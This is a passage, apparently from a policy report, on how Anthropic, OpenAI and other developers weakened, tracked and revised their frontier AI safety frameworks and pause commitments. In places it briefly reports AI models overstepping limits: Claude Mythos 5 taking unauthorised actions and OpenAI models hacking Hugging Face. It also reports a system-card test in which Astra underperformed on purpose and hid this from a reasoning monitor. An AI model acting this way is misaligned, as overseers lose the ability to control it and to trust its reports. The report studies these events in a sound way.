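Amodei's account of hiring supports the point about reliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, which then often become more interested in the practice. He did not specifically mention the pause commitment, but a promise to pause could attract staff and put pressure on rivals in the same way.

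Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He acknowledged that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. He expected that moving away from that impression would upset some people.

Both sides are partly right. Anthropic had been public from the start about its power to amend the policy, and a careful reader of the competitor clause could have known that the promise was conditional. But Anthropic put the commitment in the opening summary and the exception in a footnote, so it shares the blame if people thought the promise was firmer than it was. Withdrawing the commitment did not break Anthropic's rules, but it did disappoint an expectation that the company had encouraged and benefited from.

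Williams and Freund, the GovAI analysts, first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They concluded that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't honor. They also valued the Risk Reports and the roadmap for making Anthropic more transparent, although both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. But they feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything comparable. They thought the overall effect would depend on how those companies responded and how Anthropic carried out its new policy.

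Their argument depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old commitment. If not, version 3.0 mainly removed a false assurance, but if so, the company gave up a real pause in exchange for better reporting. Nobody can now find out, because Anthropic withdrew the commitment before keeping it would have required a long and costly stop.

### What the amendment procedure achieved

Anthropic handled the withdrawal well in terms of change control. The policy's amendment rule requires Anthropic to get the board's approval, publish the new text by the day it takes effect, and record the differences. Anthropic also gave its main reason in the introduction, and an employee who had led the work defended the withdrawal under his own name.

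Critics could therefore argue about the decision itself from the first day. That was an improvement on October 2024, when Anthropic left its broader competitor clause out of the changelog. The record's one weakness was the changelog entry for version 3.0, where Anthropic only called the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and linked to a separate announcement. For the much smaller April and July updates, Anthropic explained its reasons in the policy itself.

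None of this protected the commitment, because the amendment rule controls who approves a change and when the public sees it but sets no standard for the reasons. Anthropic only had to persuade its own board. It did not have to show that the danger had fallen, that its safeguards had improved, or that a rival had behaved recklessly, and the people who had relied on the promise had no vote. A stricter rule might have delayed the withdrawal or required better evidence for it, but as long as a company can amend its policy, it can remove even the most important part.

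The procedure also applies only to the policy, not to the goals in the roadmap or to promises the chief executive makes in an essay. By the end of the year, some of Anthropic's most important safety measures were outside the policy.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

Anthropic paused some of its work twice in the months after it withdrew the commitment. The first pause followed two incidents that it reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned safeguard and security tasks to the researchers who carry out pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Axios' *Anthropic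 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old job.

Those exit criteria resemble part of a pause commitment, because they made the teams' return depend on their results. But Anthropic set the criteria after the incidents, and it could have chosen not to stop.

In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. Anthropic sounded less willing to act alone in the filing for its stock market listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators inside the company but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did.

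By November, Anthropic may have crossed its threshold for automated research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before the listing. It also repeats a claim by CASRAI, a research administration organisation, that the filing's wording on the threshold for accelerated AI development had changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met" by 10 November. This evidence is second-hand, and in September METR (2026) had thought it unlikely that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Both could be right, because a doubling in the speed of progress also meets the threshold.

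If the filing did change in this way, the change supports Karnofsky's argument that a company will more readily admit to crossing a threshold if it doesn't then have to stop. The support is limited because METR and other outsiders had questioned Anthropic's judgement about the same danger. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) headed his discussion of Anthropic's case on automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

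On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in which prominent figures condemned the company for racing to build AI that can improve itself. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Techkoll reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was the company's competitive advantage. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic had followed its amendment rule, but dropping the commitment still hurt its reputation.

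Twelve days later, Amodei announced the pause on general releases and a delay in pretraining the next model of at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then had. The delay was mainly meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted it, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models.

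Anthropic found its safeguards inadequate for the next model and waited, but no threshold in its policy required the delay. Crossing the research threshold would have required one only if Anthropic's rivals were far behind or had all contained the risk. The policy allows but does not require other pauses, which Anthropic says it "would strongly consider".

How much the delays achieve is uncertain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, Lifland's model predicts it would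 postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures measure only the delay, and six weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whether the company has slowed down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be a serious deception and that an employee would probably expose it. An employee could expose a fake pause more easily if Anthropic published the standard it is waiting to meet.

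In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He described the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current text. It could therefore end the delays, or drop the 14-day wait, without amending its policy or recording the decision in a changelog.

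## What do version histories and outside trackers catch, and what do they miss?

Outsiders can learn that a developer has weakened a commitment from the developer's own version history, or from the groups and automated services that track its documents. Both are good at catching deleted text, but they are less reliable when a few edited words change what a rule requires, or when a company leaves one document unchanged and puts its new commitments in another.

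### What a good record contains

A developer should number and date each version of its framework and keep every old version online, so that people can tell which rules applied on the day of a release. A redline shows every edit, including any the company did not think worth mentioning, but it doesn't explain the reasons for them. A changelog can, and it should also state whether each change makes a pause more or less likely, since a company can describe almost any edit as a clarification.

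Anthropic's revision of April 2026 shows why a single record is not enough. On its public update page, Anthropic described "two minor updates" to the policy and wrote that neither significantly changed its substance. In the policy's own changelog, it listed three changes and acknowledged that one involved "some substantive changes". The update page left out a change to how the company uses staff feedback on its Risk Reports, but Anthropic also published a redline where anyone could look for it.

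Critics need old copies of a policy to prove that its wording changed. Anthropic still hosts version 2.2 of its policy, the last to contain its unilateral pause commitment. However, in the current policy it promises only to keep the current version online, while for its Frontier Safety Roadmap it promises to keep past versions available too. Outside archives can help if a developer removes an old version. AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, has a copy of the beta framework that OpenAI published in 2023.

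The five developers keep very different records:

| Developer | Framework | Older versions | Redlines | Changelog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | All listed on one page | Five, for eight revisions | Detailed, usually with reasons |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | An outside archive has the 2023 beta | None known | An appendix that omits some changes |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Numbered, but no single list known | None known | Brief and general |
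| Meta | First framework, February 2025 | None before it | None known | Nothing to record in a first version |
| xAI | Dated 30 December 2025 | Two earlier texts from 2025, under a different title | None known | None known |

OpenAI's entry may soon change, because the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The framework's name in that document still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

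### The redlines that Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic has published redlines for version 2.2 and for all four revisions since version 3.0, which were the easiest for readers to check on their own. Its list of versions in May 2026 had no redlines for 2.0 and 3.0, its two largest rewrites, or for 2.1, in which it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance.

There is an innocent explanation for two of the gaps. A redline of a complete rewrite strikes out nearly every old line and marks nearly every new one as an insertion, so it tells readers little. But Anthropic could have published a table that traced each old commitment to its replacement. For version 3.0, part of it might have looked like this:

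| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. | It recommends this to the whole industry, and must delay only in two situations involving competitors. | Weaker |
| It may lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones. | It must delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. | Weaker |
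| It applies level 3 protections to models that help amateurs make known biological weapons. | It will maintain or improve these protections, whatever its rivals do. | Similar |

Outsiders had to compare the versions themselves. Williams and Freund compared version 3.0 with its predecessors for GovAI, but readers had to wait for their analysis, and a company can't count on experts volunteering to explain every revision. Version 2.1 made too few changes to excuse the lack of a redline, which would have shown the missing promise at once.

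Anthropic has since added another useful record. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the policy has changed since the previous report, starting with the threshold for automated research. People who read the report to learn whether the models are dangerous can therefore also see whether Anthropic has changed what it counts as dangerous.

### Who watches from outside

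The Midas Project, a nonprofit whose short public profile does not name its funders, runs two of the best-known trackers. Its Watchtower site records changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Staff read the documents, compare them with what the company has done, and ask the company to respond. Its Seoul Tracker grades how well companies have kept the promises they made at the 2024 summit. The grades reflect the group's opinion of each policy and of any evidence that the company follows it.

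METR, also a nonprofit, is less critical. It sorts the contents of published frameworks by subject without grading them, so that readers can see, for example, which ones provide for halting development. By METR's count, twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments and twelve had published a policy. METR works closely with some of these developers and advised Anthropic on its first policy, so it has unusual expertise but is less independent of the companies.

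AI Lab Watch is largely the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who reads the policies closely and judges their quality. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he called the 2025 version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". No comparison tool could make this judgment, but the tracker could end if he stopped working on it.

Automated services cover far more documents. Open Terms Archive, a public project, has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025. It aims to show how providers regulate the use of their products, not when they will stop training a model. Its software can also lose track of a document, and the project asks volunteers to restore these "failing terms".

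ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms and tracks documents including safety frameworks. Anyone can read its archive for free, and it sells alerts. But in October 2026 its list of platforms did not include Meta, and it described its monitoring of Google DeepMind as "pending".

| Tracker | Method | Coverage | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | Staff investigate changes and violations | Major AI companies | Findings on events of February 2026 |
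| Seoul Tracker | Staff grade policies | Signatories of the Seoul commitments | Report in February 2025 |
| METR's comparison | Researchers sort clauses by subject | Twelve frameworks | Edition of December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | One expert reads and judges | Leading developers | Stein-Perlman identified xAI's breach in August 2025 |
| Open Terms Archive | Software compares texts twice a day | 56 documents from 12 services | Collection began in November 2025 |
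| ConductAtlas | Software compares texts, daily where possible | 59 AI platforms | Changes logged in October 2026 |

Even recent expert comparisons become outdated quickly. METR's December 2025 edition predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so it describes a pause commitment that no longer exists.

### What the trackers have caught

The Seoul Tracker found the simplest kind of failure, a missing document. Companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and on 19 February The Midas Project (2025) announced that companies had fallen short of their promises. This kind of finding is hard to dispute because anyone can check whether a document was published without judging its quality.

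Two weeks later, the group noticed that Anthropic had removed some commitments from a page on its website, which it had renamed from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub". Anthropic and other companies had made these voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023. According to People of Color in Tech (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal was unintentional and "isn't a change in substance". He said that Anthropic still followed the commitments and was working on a fix.

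The tracker was right that the text had been removed, but Clark may have been right that the promise still stood. Deleting a web page is weak evidence that a company has abandoned a commitment, but it makes the commitment harder to enforce. A one-line note on the day of the change would have prevented the confusion.

In 2025 and 2026 Watchtower examined the disputes over how OpenAI, xAI and Google applied their rules. It also caught that Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy a California law on safety frameworks, shortly before the law took effect. Even a perfect redline of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have missed this. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. She argues that only Anthropic's vague promises have legal force as a result, because its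 detailed ones stayed in the policy.

Anthropic gives a different reason for the separation. It wants to keep its policy focused on the most important measures against catastrophic risks and deal with regulatory requirements elsewhere. That is reasonable drafting, but readers now have to follow two documents. The same is true at OpenAI, which published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that it applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to new legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. A tracker that covers only one document could miss that a promise has moved between the two or been dropped in the process.

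### Why software flags the wrong changes

ConductAtlas (2026) recorded updates to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on 6 July, 21 July and 11 August 2026. In the first, a title line disappeared and the word "Loading…" appeared next to the page's share button, and the service counted two modified sentences. In the second, a link to a post about AI safety replaced a link to a post about teenagers. In the third, OpenAI featured a different article on the page.

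None of these edits changed OpenAI's rules. The service correctly rated each one low-severity, so it did not mislead anyone who read the entries. But a reader who gets three false alarms in five weeks may ignore the next alert.

A more serious problem is that the page that triggered these alerts is an eight-sentence announcement that links to the framework. If OpenAI replaced the linked document without editing the announcement, comparing versions of the announcement would show no change. Tracking software has to follow the file that contains the rules and store a copy each time it changes.

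An edit to a web page can also suggest a policy change that has not happened. On 19 August, ConductAtlas found that OpenAI had dropped the Preparedness Framework from the featured resources on its safety page. A day earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had disclosed early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI kept using the framework, and classified Astra as Critical under it on 1 September. But someone who saw only the page change and the disclosure might have suspected that OpenAI was abandoning the framework's rule for Critical models just as it began to apply.

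### How three words can change a rule

Software can miss changes in the text itself, such as one that Anthropic made in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company had previously excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that its level 3 security must stop. According to the changelog, the new version excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders".

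Leaving aside the word "both", a redline of those two phrases would delete "highly" and insert "insiders and". That is three words, in what a program might count as a single modified sentence. By that measure the change is half the size of OpenAI's loading label. To see what it does, a reader has to think of different people who might steal a model:

| Possible thief | Earlier exclusion | New exclusion |
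|---|---|---|
| An employee with no special skills, acting alone | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| A skilled security engineer, acting alone | Not excluded | Excluded |
| An employee with no special skills whom a state has bribed or threatened | Not excluded by this phrase | Excluded |
| A highly skilled engineer working for a state | Excluded | Excluded |

Deleting "highly" and inserting "and" each widened the exclusion. The standard used to exclude only thieves who were both highly skilled and compromised by a state, but it now excludes any who are either skilled or connected to a state.

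Readers also need the rest of the policy to assess the case of the bribed employee. Since version 2.0, Anthropic had separately excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and a state that bribes an employee may be running such a programme. The new wording may therefore have changed little in that case. The clearest loss of protection is against the skilled engineer acting alone.

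An expert must then decide how much this matters. Anthropic argued that a biological catastrophe of the kind it feared would involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought these people were more likely to get such a model by finding a universal way around its refusals than by theft, and that few employees could steal it. For the risks from automated research, Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by the AI than about theft.

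These are real reasons, but one employee who stole the weights and posted them online could also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. Whether the change was sensible depends on how likely that is, which can't be determined by comparing the two texts. Anthropic's update page called the change "a minor revision". A more useful entry would have described it as a weakening that the company considered justified, and named the people Anthropic no longer promised to stop.

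Software can highlight the change from "could" to "seems likely" in Anthropic's July 2026 definition of automated research, but only someone who understands the rule will see that the threshold is now harder to meet.

### Changes that leave no trace in the text

Even an expert with a complete redline of a policy will still miss a company's new interpretation of an unchanged rule, and will have trouble judging compliance if the rule is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found their commitments too vague to predict what companies would do or to establish whether they had done what they promised. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards and later installs weaker ones, the version history will accurately show that the text hasn't changed, but it will be little help in deciding whether the company broke its promise.

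Researchers can also look for policy changes by testing the models themselves. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, which repeatedly tests which subjects a model will refuse to discuss. They tested OpenAI's moderation tool, two OpenAI models, and DeepSeek (in English and Chinese) on more than 400 social issues. They found evidence that their method can detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones.

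A similar system could repeatedly test released models with dangerous requests and report when their protections became easier to get around. Its operators would have to handle successful attacks carefully. A model might also refuse less often because of a technical fault, rather than because the company decided to lower its standard. The tests could not show whether a company had trained a model it should have paused, or how its staff were using one. For those questions, outsiders would still depend on the company's records and on employees willing to speak.

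### Does exposure change what companies do?

At first, few people scrutinized companies' safety frameworks. In May 2024, the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* complained that people paid almost no attention to what the frameworks said or whether companies followed them. People mostly noticed which companies had one. A company could therefore publish a weak framework and get most of the credit it would have gotten for a strong one.

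Public attention has since led to some small corrections. Clark promised a fix after the Midas Project noticed the missing White House commitments. Anthropic reworded two passages in April 2026 because readers had found them unclear. It has also published a redline with every revision since version 3.0, after doing so for only one of the previous four. Criticism may have encouraged this change, although the recent revisions were also smaller and easier to mark up.

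There is less evidence that exposure makes companies keep burdensome promises. After the dispute over Deep Think, Google rewrote its rule, which made a new assessment easier to avoid. OpenAI promised in February 2026 to clarify its rule on internal use, but nearly seven months later it was still linking to the 2025 framework. For a company that has publicly broken a rule, changing the rule is often easier than changing its conduct.

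Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who pay for enormous training runs would not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. On this view, embarrassment matters only if it hurts the company more than the pause would. A critical article probably won't do that, but losing important staff or customers might.

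Exposure can also draw in people with more power than the trackers. Two days after Anthropic published version 3.0, the Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee (2026) released a statement calling reports of the company's retreat "deeply troubling". Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, linked the retreat to pressure from the Department of War, which wanted fewer limits on its use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had instead cited the danger of pausing while its rivals continued. The public learned of the change quickly, but Foushee and Anthropic still gave different reasons for it, even with an accurate text available. The statement did not lead Anthropic to restore the commitment.

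### Does shaming punish the companies that promise most?

A list of violations can make a company look worse for making more promises and stating them precisely. Suppose company A makes twenty precise promises and breaks two, while company B makes two promises so vague that nobody can show it has broken them. The list would have two entries for A and none for B, even though A kept eighteen promises that B never made. If journalists and customers rely on the list, A will have a reason to promise less next time.

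A serious objection to trackers that only record failures is that the companies with the most complete records are also the easiest to criticise. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy and disclosed four of its own shortfalls, which gives critics plenty of material. Meta's first framework can't be checked for contradictions with an earlier version because none exists. xAI's breach came to light because the company had set a numerical limit and then published the score that exceeded it.

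But a company that can keep the benefits of a promise after breaking it has little reason to be careful about what it promises. Without a penalty, it would gain as much from a strict framework it ignores as from one it follows. In the Midas Project's announcement of its Seoul findings, Jimmy Pham argued that governments and civil society should stop companies from profiting from promises they break.

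A fairer tracker would score how much a company has promised separately from how well it has kept its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows that the first score is feasible. It estimates that a company could score 54 percent, three times the median, just by adopting the best practices its peers already use. In the example above, B would then have a low score for its promises instead of an apparently clean record.

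Trackers should also record improvements, and treat a weakening less harshly if the company announces and explains it than if the company hides it. For OpenAI's 2025 revision, such a tracker would have listed both the firmer promise to halt at the Critical level and the narrower testing promises, and marked which changes OpenAI left out of its changelog.

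## How much notice should come before a change, and may rules change when a model is near the threshold?

If a company weakens a rule long before any model reaches the threshold, outsiders have time to argue about the change. If it does so a week before a release, they have little time to respond and may suspect that the company changed the rule to avoid breaking it.

Anthropic lowered a security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released the first model that needed that level of protection. In August 2026, OpenAI found that a model might have reached the highest threshold in its framework. OpenAI had not yet published a standard for safeguards at that level, and it then announced that it would rewrite the framework.

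### What developers promise about notice

None of the five major developers appears to promise the public any notice before a weaker rule takes effect. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will publish a new text "prior to or on its effective date", so it can announce a weaker rule and start relying on it the same day.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to review the text at least once a year but sets no minimum wait before a change. A fast track for dangers that develop quickly helps OpenAI respond sooner, but it does not slow down changes that weaken the framework.

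OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, allows the company to give notice after a change. It will publish material changes and its reasons "within 30 days of the update", so a weaker rule could be in force for a month before the public learned of it.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no known waiting period either. At the Seoul summit they agreed to publish changes and their reasons, but they did not promise to do so in advance.

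### The eight days before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the level 3 security standard, took effect on 14 May 2025. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3 protections.

The next day, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of lowering the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. He pointed out that Anthropic counted insiders as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process model weights, but had not said which systems it meant. If it meant every tool for working with the weights except a tightly restricted interface, the exclusion could cover a large share of the company's technical staff.

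Greenblatt thought the change could also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminal groups often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. It might also make the standard harder for staff to enforce. Employees can judge their company's security by considering how easily they could steal the weights, but under the new text, finding that they could do it easily would no longer show that the company was violating its standard.

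Anthropic said it made the change because insider theft was not a major part of the risks that level 3 was meant to address. Greenblatt replied that people might steal a model simply because it was valuable, and that it could then spread to others who would use it to do harm. He also noted that level 3 security had to be good enough for every model below the level 4 threshold, including models that could seriously speed up AI research.

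He suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance before the change, since it otherwise had little reason to lower the standard that week. But he acknowledged several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or temporarily fixed a problem found in a late security assessment. It might also have concluded only after 14 May that the model needed level 3 protections, though that would have left at most eight days before the release.

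The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke its policy. Anthropic had explained why it cared less about insiders, but not why it changed the standard just before applying it. The company did publish a redline, and Greenblatt praised Anthropic for tracking and explaining its revisions. He thought most other companies had worse policies.

### What a 60-day rule would have changed

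Suppose Anthropic had promised to publish any weakening 60 days before it took effect, while strengthenings could apply at once.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | What would have happened under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | No change to the policy | This is the last day to publish a weaker standard for use on 22 May. |
| 31 March | Version 2.1 took effect. | Its weakenings wait until 30 May. |
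| 14 May | Version 2.2 took effect. | Anthropic publishes the new exclusion, but the old standard still applies. |
| 22 May | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. | The company needs to meet the old standard or use equivalent interim measures. |
| 23 May | Greenblatt published his criticism. | Anthropic has 51 days to respond before the change takes effect. |
| 13 July | No change to the policy | The new exclusion takes effect. |

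The rule might not have delayed the release. If Anthropic already met the old standard, it could have gone ahead on 22 May. If not, its executives could have approved equivalent interim measures. The company would have had to wait, for up to 52 days, only if neither option was possible.

It could have avoided that wait by planning further ahead, but adding the exclusion in version 2.1 would still have been too late, because the change would have taken effect on 30 May, eight days after the actual release.

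Anthropic's promise to define the next level's thresholds, which it dropped in version 2.1, would also still have been in force when Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic might have kept that promise anyway with the thresholds it added in the same version.

The immediate gain in safety might have been small. Greenblatt himself did not think temporarily weaker security for this model was a very big deal. The larger benefit would have been to make Anthropic either rely on the old standard publicly or explain why it could not. Outsiders still don't know whether Claude Opus 4 would have met that standard.

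### What OpenAI did when Astra neared the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI had described security controls and example safeguards only for High models.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, OpenAI was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also monitored all uses of Astra as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay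 the release.

Another pause came after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, the company stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand its monitoring. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, and restarted it on 28 August.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its framework, because it needed to go beyond the existing text. Two weeks later, on 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert tests, OpenAI found that the model could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

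The company followed some parts of its framework more clearly than others:

| What the framework provided for | What OpenAI did | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards at a Critical standard. | It paused work that did not meet its stricter controls, and continued other work. | Unclear, because it published lists of controls but no Critical standard |
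| Use safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. | It added isolation, encryption and monitoring, and paused work that lacked the required protections. | Good, if the safeguards were strong enough |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before a model reaches Critical. | It announced a rewrite but classified and released Astra under the old text. | Poor, although this was an expectation and not a promise |
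| Release the model only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. | It concluded that they did, and released Astra two days later. | Good, by OpenAI's own judgement |

Read strictly, the halt would have required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had a complete Critical standard. OpenAI can answer that the halt ends once it has "specified" its safeguards, and that it had specified stricter controls by 7 August. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard first. One could also argue that the halt did not apply until OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. But OpenAI has written that it sometimes treats a model as crossing a threshold when it cannot rule that out, and it responded with similar caution in August.

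Astra is still one of the clearest examples of a published threshold slowing a model's development. OpenAI delayed valuable work and disclosed its concern within a day. The missing standard makes it harder to judge whether OpenAI did enough.

For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That is a large improvement, and OpenAI also used other protections. But the framework does not specify what percentage of such requests a Critical model should refuse.

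The evidence on monitoring was mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company told Astra to perform badly on purpose and hide this from a monitor reading its reasoning. On one set of questions, the monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly 100 percent for Sol. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions. A standard written in advance could have specified how to weigh such results.

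OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December, more than three months after announcing the rewrite. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which is an overview of its protections during research, internal use and public release, not a revised framework. It is also unclear how the company has organised the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

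OpenAI kept the old text and so avoided rewriting the rules for Astra just before its release. But it gave notice of a rewrite without showing a draft, so critics had no new wording to assess and could not tell how long the existing halt rule would last.

### How to protect a rule near its threshold

A developer could adopt a fixed waiting period for changes that weaken its rules but let changes that strengthen them take effect at once. The company can usually loosen an overly strict rule later, even if the rule does some harm in the meantime, but no amendment could recover a dangerous model that someone might steal because a rule was too loose.

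Many revisions loosen a rule in one respect and tighten it in another, as Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for new weapons did. A company could apply the stricter part immediately and delay the looser part. If the two were hard to separate, it could treat the whole change as a weakening. That would also remove the incentive to describe a weakening as a clarification.

Sixty days' notice may be too long for a policy that changes often. Anthropic's four revisions between April and July 2026 came 27, 27 and 43 days apart, so some changes would not yet have taken effect when the next one came. Thirty days might be enough for a careful reading, since Anthropic gives outside reviewers of its Risk Reports that long to comment. In May 2025, a 30-day notice rule would have kept the old security standard in force until 13 June.

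The waiting period would be more useful if the company invited public comments on a draft and answered the main objections when it published the final text. In the discussion of Greenblatt's criticism, one commenter suggested that even a short comment period could help. Greenblatt agreed that the public needs time to understand a change and respond before it is too late. But he also said that this kind of criticism took him a lot of time, and that he had other concerns he had not published. If few experts have time to comment, a company could learn little from a consultation, and it could also ignore what it did learn.

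A freeze would go further by stopping the company from weakening a rule while it evaluates a model. But large developers are almost always evaluating something, so a freeze on the whole policy might never end. It would be better to freeze the rules only for the model being tested. Even then, a company could weaken the rule first and start the formal evaluation the next day. Greenblatt thought delaying an evaluation to do this would be especially bad.

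To prevent this, the company could judge each model by the rules in force when its training began, which lawyers call grandfathering. To weaken a rule for a model, the company would then have to act before training started, and so before it knew exactly how capable the model would become. Stricter rules adopted later should still apply, or the company could escape them by starting training early.

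This option depends on a clear starting date, which companies often do not publish. For example, if Anthropic had started training Claude Opus 4 before 15 October 2024, the model would have come under version 1.0 and its stricter promise about level 4. A company may also build many models from one original training run. Google defines a model by its original run, which would keep them all under the same text. That would stop a company from using a minor update to claim a new starting date, but it could keep an outdated rule in force for years.

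These options would have affected Claude Opus 4 and Astra differently:

| Option | Claude Opus 4 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait for weakenings | The old security standard applies until 13 July. | OpenAI could not have loosened the Critical rule between 7 August and the release. |
| Public comment | Critics see the new exclusion before Anthropic relies on it. | OpenAI has to publish a draft and not only its intention to rewrite the framework. |
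| Freeze during evaluation | The change does not apply if the evaluation began before 14 May. | OpenAI can add a Critical standard but cannot loosen the halt. |
| Text in force when training began | The old standard applies even after 13 July. | The halt applies if training began after April 2025, whatever OpenAI later writes. |

Combining the approaches would avoid some of their drawbacks. A company could apply a weaker rule immediately to models it has not begun training, because the public would usually have months to respond before their release. For models already in training, the weaker rule would take effect after 60 days. The company could then still correct a bad rule for existing models, but would have little to gain from a last-minute change.

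The notice period should also apply when a company uses an exception already in its framework. Otherwise the company could avoid the notice period by invoking its competitor clause instead of amending the rule.

### Why a company may need to change a rule late

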